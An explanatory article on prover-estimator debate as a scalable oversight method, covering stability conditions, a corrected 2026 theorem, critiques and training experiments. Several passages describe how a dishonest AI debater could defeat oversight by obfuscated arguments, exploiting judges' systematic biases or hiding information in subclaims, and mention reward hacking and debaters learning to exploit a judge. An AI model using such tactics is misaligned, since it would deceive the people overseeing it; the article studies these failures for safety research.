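Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 60 studies are sound and favourable, and 40 of them are. An estimator wants to cast doubt on the drug while staying nearly right about each study. The verdict changes only if at least ten of the 40 good studies are bad, so the estimator claims a 20% chance that ten of them, chosen at random, are bad. Each good study is then bad with probability 20% × 10/40 = 5%. An error of 5 percentage points on each good study has changed the probability of the verdict by 20 points, so ρ is at least 4. It is also at most 4,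 because an estimator with an error of at most e per study can claim that at most 40e of the good studies are bad on average. Overturning the verdict takes at least ten bad studies, so the estimator can give that outcome a probability of at most 40e/10 = 4e.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, arrive at the same number by considering how someone would check a false claim. If a prover says that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support a claim, but in truth no majority does, then at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support must be miscounted, so checking one of them at random exposes the lie with probability at least 1/4. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper could reverse the verdict, and ρ is 50. One false subclaim is also enough to defeat an argument whose subclaims must all be true. When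 they are all true, its ρ is the number of subclaims.

### What each side can earn

The main theorem has two halves. The first is completeness. It assumes that some prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim in its argument, and that each step of the argument is ρ-stable. Such a prover, if honest, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, however powerful. The second half is soundness: for every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average earnings to at most

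(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error term that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 0.0625. A prover that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.05 + η, so honesty pays better as long as η is below 0.0125.

The growing stakes protect the honest prover. Suppose the right answer is yes, but the estimator gives it a probability of only 0.6. The estimator gains 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.025 from this error on the opening stake. If it then tells the truth about the subclaims, its new distribution contradicts its old estimate, and the prover wins 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05. To stay consistent, the estimator has to be wrong about the subclaims too, and since ρ = 2, it must be wrong by at least 0.2 about one of them, which the prover picks. The error can fall to 0.1 in the next round and 0.05 in the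 one after, but the stake doubles each time, so the estimator still loses 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 at the human check. Whenever it stops lying, it loses 0.05, twice the 0.025 it gained.

### Why a good estimator exists

Soundness is harder to prove, because the estimator may be unable to work out which subclaims are true. The proof shows that the estimator needs only probabilities that this particular prover cannot tell from the truth, meaning that no allegation the prover makes is right more often, on average over the questions, than the probabilities imply.

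The proof constructs such probabilities by online gradient descent, a regret-minimising method. It starts with arbitrary probabilities and looks for a test, built from the prover's own strategy, that separates them from the true answers by more than a small margin δ. If it finds one, it shifts the probabilities to make that test less successful and looks again. The true answers are a fixed strategy that would have beaten the current probabilities by more than δ on each of these tests. If the search never ended, the method's average regret against that strategy could not shrink to zero, as it must. So after a limited number of steps, no such test is left. The prover can then expect at most 2δ from each round and from the human check. Its only other reward is the opening stake, which it wins about as often as its answer is correct.

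Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because every step compares the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The procedure proves that a suitable estimator exists and that its size is limited. The estimator may consult the prover's strategy at every step of its own computation. Its size grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims per round, since ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations of true and false, so q has to stay fixed as questions get longer.

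The result assumes access to the prover's strategy. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving replied that the two are meant to have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He did not expect the result to hold if the prover was a much stronger model.

### Equilibrium, with and without stability

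The estimator in the proof is built for one prover and might do badly against another. The equilibrium result therefore concerns a Stackelberg game, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator plays a best response. Suppose that the prover could answer every subclaim on all but a fraction ε of questions, and that its arguments would be stable on all but a fraction ε. Then in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Two of the five ε's account for questions on which one of the two conditions fails, one accounts for η, and two account for the equilibrium being only approximate. With ε = 1%, average accuracy is above 95%, but any particular answer could still be wrong.

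Stability matters only for completeness. Suppose each step of an honest argument has ten subclaims that must all be true, but the stakes are set for ρ = 2. The estimator can declare a true claim certainly false, then say that exactly one of its ten subclaims is false but that it doesn't know which. Its error falls from 1 to 0.1, then to 0.01 and 0.001, while the stake only doubles each round. The honest prover ends up with 0.001 instead of 0.0625.

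The upper limit on a prover's earnings still holds in such a case. With η = 0.000625, a prover that earns 0.06 against a best-responding estimator must be right at least 95% of the time, whether or not its arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that stability is required for usefulness but not for safety. This safety consists mostly of a warning to developers. When honesty earns only 0.001, a prover has almost no incentive to be honest, but developers can see from the low earnings that they have no grounds for trusting its answers.

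### The 2026 correction

The main theorem of the 2025 preprint was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are co-authors on the July 2026 revision, found the error and fixed it. The problem was in the definition of stability. The preprint measured the estimator's errors by its conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is given the outcomes of the earlier ones). The revision uses marginal probabilities (how likely each subclaim is overall).

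The 2025 forum post illustrates the difference with a stable argument in which an estimator that gives every subclaim a probability of 90% should give the main claim, say, 95%. If all the subclaims are true, errors of 10 points have shrunk to 5, which corresponds to ρ = 1/2, the value the old theorem used. But an estimator can also assign a 10% chance to all the subclaims being false together. Every subclaim then still has a probability of 90%, but so does the main claim, so the error doesn't shrink. The old definition did not cover this estimator because its conditional probabilities are far off. Given that one subclaim is false, the estimator gives all the others a probability of zero. Under the new definition, ρ can never be below 1 if any combination of wrong subclaims would change the verdict.

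The definition, the protocol and the bounds all changed as a result. In the table, n is the length of the question.

| | 2025 preprint | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of the estimator's errors | conditional probabilities | marginal probabilities |
| Stability in the main theorem | ρ = 1/2 | general ρ |
| What the estimator states | one conditional probability at a time | the whole joint distribution |
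| Growth of the stakes per round | 8/ε | ρ |
| Honest prover earns at least | (1 − ε)/n | 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Any prover earns at most | accuracy/n + η | accuracy/ρ^(d+1) + η |
| Accuracy at equilibrium | above 1 − 4ε | above 1 − 5ε |

The old bound guaranteed an honest prover a reward of about 1/n, even if the full argument was as long as n² or n³. The new bound depends on how stable the argument is. Debate can still save a great deal of work. If each claim is split into 99 subclaims, three rounds cover 970,299 pieces, and with ρ = 4 an honest prover earns at least 1/256.

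The revision also omits a result that had made stability look attainable. The preprint proved that an argument could be made stable if enough independent evidence supported every human judgement in it. The construction took majority votes over the evidence, following John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Voting suppresses errors that occur independently, but a dishonest estimator can claim that the errors occur together. Under the new definition, a vote among 99 pieces of evidence that all agree has a ρ of 99/50, or just under 2. If ten such votes must all succeed, ρ is about 20, twice what it would be for ten plain subclaims.

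In October 2026 the three researchers who found the error published a further protocol with Brown-Cohen. Li and colleagues' protocol covers the same class of problems, but the prover again states which subclaims are true. The opponent then has two options. It can show that the argument is more sensitive than the agreed ρ allows, and the prover loses at once, or it can pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure. If the main claim is false, each pick lands on a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. With ρ = 2 and three rounds, one debate exposes a lie at least one time in eight, and 35 debates expose it with 99% probability. In the factoring example, the opponent wins without looking for the factor, because ten assertions that must all be true have a ρ of 10, which is above the agreed limit.

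Honesty is then the best strategy on each question, whatever the other side does. This result still requires stability, but not averaging over questions or the Stackelberg condition. Li and colleagues also prove that if the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every step, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed subclaim. Handling less stable arguments with fewer queries would therefore require some assumption about how human judgements relate to one another. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said of obfuscated arguments in general, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

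## Whether the guarantees survive training and fallible judges

### Arguments in which every step must hold

Beth Barnes, whose experiments had brought obfuscated arguments to light, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post in 2025. She was impressed by the technical work, but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive oversight. The protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 post that had introduced the problem, she wrote, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. (She expected a new title in the next version, but the July 2026 revision kept the old one.)

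Barnes had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to also accept honest arguments that are long and delicate, such as a proof in which every step has to be correct. Small doubts add up over the steps of a proof, and the 2025 stability condition excluded any argument in which errors could accumulate.

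She thought obfuscation might be rare in practice, either because dishonest debaters find such arguments hard to construct or because honest ones usually have a short, stable argument available. She thought the second reason had easy counterexamples, such as translation that a model has learned without paired texts. She also thought the problem might be solved by a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Debaters with a good grasp of mathematics, for example, can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even when the full proof is long. Li and colleagues leave a similar idea open, since the opponent in their protocol does not use its own ability to solve the subclaims.

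Irving agreed with Barnes. He said that earlier experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and hoped for more studies with human participants and for datasets that probe obfuscation. Barnes wanted judges to be well trained and to engage deeply, and wanted debate to reach the right answer with very high reliability, not just beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Jacob Pfau, who has also worked on debate with Irving, suggested a dataset in which debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

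The 2026 definition of stability admits the arguments that Barnes said were excluded, but the guarantee for some of them is weak. If an argument needs all q of its subclaims, then ρ = q and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/q^(d+1). With ten subclaims per round and three rounds, that is 1/10,000. For comparison, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers ordinary recursive debate with an opponent who picks branches at random. That opponent finds a single hidden flaw with probability 1/q^d, or 1/1,000 in the same example. The new protocol's guarantee for arguments of this kind is therefore no better than guessing, and Barnes's objection still holds in substance.

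Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that debaters can prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, leaving debate to handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Software fits neither approach well, because one bug can break a program and many of its requirements are too informal for Lean. For code, they suggest that the prover supply enough overlapping tests that its case does not depend on any single one.

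### The size of the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the effort that soundness demands of the estimator as comparable to the prover's own. They mean this in a complexity theorist's sense, in which a whole run of the prover's strategy counts as one gate in a circuit. The number of gates grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits and η is the error term in the bound on the prover's earnings. The first two factors multiply to 1,536 for q = 3, to 163,840 for q = 5 and to about 10.7 billion for q = 10.

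The other factors matter too. In the earlier example with ρ = 2 and three rounds, η had to be below 0.0125, so 1/η² is at least 6,400. Even with q = 3, the formula then gives about 88 million gates for every bit of the question, times a constant the theorem does not specify. The number of gates is far higher for arguments in which every step must hold. For q = ρ = 10, three rounds and ε = 1%, the equilibrium theorem sets η at one millionth, so 1/η² is a trillion.

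This growth conflicts with stability. A vote among 99 studies is stable partly because there are so many of them, but 99 × 2^297 is about 10^91. Splitting claims into fewer parts avoids this growth by using more rounds. If each claim rests on a vote among three subclaims that are all true, ρ is 1.5, and 13 rounds cover about 1.6 million pieces. The honest prover is then guaranteed about 1/292, close to the 1/256 it gets from three rounds of 99 subclaims with ρ = 4. So stable arguments with few branches can exist, as long as the evidence is nearly unanimous at every level.

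A trained estimator might not need to be nearly this large. The factor 2^(3q) appears because the proof uses a separate probability for every combination of true and false, whereas a language model can represent "exactly one of these ten is false" in a few words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a related algorithm whose complexity grows more slowly with the number of combinations but depends on the size of the debaters' networks. They don't know whether large estimators are unavoidable.

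The proof doesn't help anyone find a smaller estimator, because nobody can run its construction without the true answers. Pfau asked Barnes whether she worried that proving a suitable estimator exists was too weak a result to matter in practice. At the least, the result leaves finding one entirely to training.

### Learning to play the equilibrium

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude from their theorems that developers can train debaters with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games. It is an open question whether any method does so for language models, and Piliouras's results are a reason for doubt. When both players in matching pennies use multiplicative weights, their strategies circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it, and only the time averages of those strategies converge. A developer who deploys the last checkpoint of a training run gets the final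 strategy, not the average.

The 2026 revision does not cite the cycling theorems, and applying them to debate is an inference, not a claim Piliouras makes. The theorems assume that learners see what every action would have earned, while a debater sees only the reward for what it said. The theorems show that learning may fail to converge even in a tiny game, but they don't predict that debaters will cycle.

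The revision also recommends several updates to the estimator for each update to the prover, which would change the dynamics because the prover would always learn against something close to a best response. Matching pennies shows why this might help. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability x, and player 2 always best-responds, with tails if x is above 0.5 and heads if it is below. Player 1's average payoff is then −|2x − 1|, which rises steadily towards x = 0.5. If player 1 follows that slope in small steps, it reaches the equilibrium and stays within a step of it, although player 2 keeps flipping between heads and tails. But this depends on player 2 finding its best response, and in debate, finding the estimator's best response takes a lot of computation.

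Li and colleagues expect their own protocol, which doesn't rely on a Stackelberg equilibrium, to be much easier to train. The reward can still be sparse, since the chance that a single debate exposes a lie may be only 1/ρ^d.

Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen, Dean Foster and Elad Hazan took a different approach in 2023, which Hazan described in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*. They asked what a learner can do when a game has something like 2^1000 strategies. Hazan said that even if an AI model can supply the best response to any set of strategies played so far, no algorithm can avoid running times that grow with the size of the game. But if the model's answers include some randomness, their algorithm takes time polynomial in the logarithm of the game's size, so a game with 2^1000 strategies takes time polynomial in 1,000.

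The algorithm finds a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends a move to each player and no player gains by ignoring it. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's part of a correlated equilibrium is also an ordinary equilibrium strategy. Hazan suggested adding the randomness to the judge's probabilities or to the debater's output probabilities, but said the algorithm itself was "not yet practical".

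### A failed attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate. The models debated multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, about passages of several thousand words. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge and decided the final subclaims by majority vote.

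Training barely changed performance. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and its Brier score, which measures the squared error of its probabilities, stayed noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

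Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what gradient-based training can learn, and not just to scale, but their evidence does not establish this. The prover barely changed from its starting model, so the experiments did not test what behavior the incentives would eventually produce. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, which allows at most 20 updates in a run of 100. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and the lack of any measure of obfuscation among their limitations, and say that the results do not refute the protocol.

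They also changed the rewards. The rewards they describe match neither the rule in the 2025 preprint, which they cite, nor the 2026 one. They trained the estimator directly on the Brier score against the judge models' verdicts, and rewarded the prover for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers. Their setup lacks the zero-sum consistency check with growing stakes, on which both versions of the theorem depend. The experiment shows that small models struggle to split claims sensibly and estimate probabilities, which any version of the protocol would require.

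Training on simpler kinds of debate has gone better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies, and a judge model gives a verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that this kind of training gave the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Reward hacking is when a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training with a weaker judge model improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Neither result tests the prover-estimator theorem, though both suggest that larger models can learn something useful from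 debate before the theory of convergence is settled.

### When one debater knows more

The proof also needs the two debaters to be evenly matched. Irving admitted that the paper didn't state this assumption, because he and his colleagues had taken it for granted for years. Two copies of one model satisfy it at the start of training, but a developer would have to keep checking it as the copies learn different roles. Irving suggested in the forum thread that developers could let the estimator read the prover's reasoning or context to keep the prover from hiding anything.

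In *How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026), Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi object to this assumption and to the assumption that one debater is truthful. They replace the two debaters with a single prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such protocol can work for every computation that consults human judgement. If the output depends on every answer being right, a judge without a second debater has to check them all.

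Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The prover commits to a list of questions and answers and proves that the list leads to the claimed output, and the judge asks people about a few entries. Suppose the computation tolerates errors in 1% of the answers. If the claimed output is false, more than 1% of the list must be wrong, and 500 random checks would find an error more than 99% of the time. The number of checks depends on the tolerance, not the length of the list, at least in the version of *How to Avoid Debate* that is secure against provers with limited computing power. Another version is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but needs more questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

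A second result needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the questions and another that encodes the answers, and the judge compares them with the oracle at a random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, so the judge almost always catches a lie. This could work for a database, which a standard encoding turns into such a polynomial, but nobody has such a polynomial for human judgement.

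A protocol with only one debater still needs stability. Li and colleagues show that robustness is a special case of their condition. For example, a computation that tolerates errors in 1% of its answers has a ρ of order 100 at most. The protocol still fails on arguments in which every step must hold. The judge must also have a full description of the computation beforehand, which recursive debate does not require. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to supervise tasks that people don't know how to do.

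### When the judge is wrong

Human judges can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined people who believe claims that sound positive and doubt claims that sound negative. The prover can exploit this bias because it writes the subclaims. If the estimator gives a claim probability p, the prover can restate the claim in words that people will accept and allege that p was too low, or in words that they will reject and allege that p was too high. With the better choice, p differs from the human verdict by at least 0.5. The estimator can then predict the human verdict on the new wording, which contradicts p and loses at the consistency check, or stay consistent with p and lose at the human check.

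Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for a much larger computation in which people would judge every branch. Safety requires that the full computation be safe even if it contains small errors, and that training for debate produce something close to that computation. Systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe, however closely debate approximates it. He thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error, but called the problem "a big issue". His example was AI systems that do safety research, since people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work.

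Carro and colleagues tested how well debate corrects mistaken beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known technologies, and human judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one side did not help. With weighted votes from several judges of the same debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

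Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The human judges' improvement over no debate is encouraging, but random guessing would be right half the time on the same questions, and their results fall well short of Barnes's standard of very high reliability. The debaters were also not trained to win, and training might make them better at defending false answers as well as true ones.

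Errors like these matter more in protocols where the judge reads very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras and three colleagues count the bits of a debate that a judge must read. For a computation with s simple logic gates, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate is in dispute, one for the gate's claimed output and two for its inputs. This is close to the minimum, since the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits for any function that depends on all n bits of its input.

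The result assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. It also measures the judge's work in bits rather than time, and a single bit could stand for a question that takes an expert a week to answer. When the verdict depends on one check, a mistake in that check decides the debate. Asking more people about the disputed step reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a bias they all share.

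### Debate as part of a safety case

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that transcripts of honest debates can disclose undesirable information even when the verdict is right, so such debates may still be unsafe in some respects.

In 2025, Marie Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched how debate could fit into a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. They suggest fine-tuning a pretrained language model through a debate process that meets the theory's requirements, and combining theorems with experimental evidence. Success at debate implies honesty in use only under further assumptions about training and deployment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol contributes to the theoretical part, but that the full sketch "has a lot more holes to fill". They single out systematic errors in human judgement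 and the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims.
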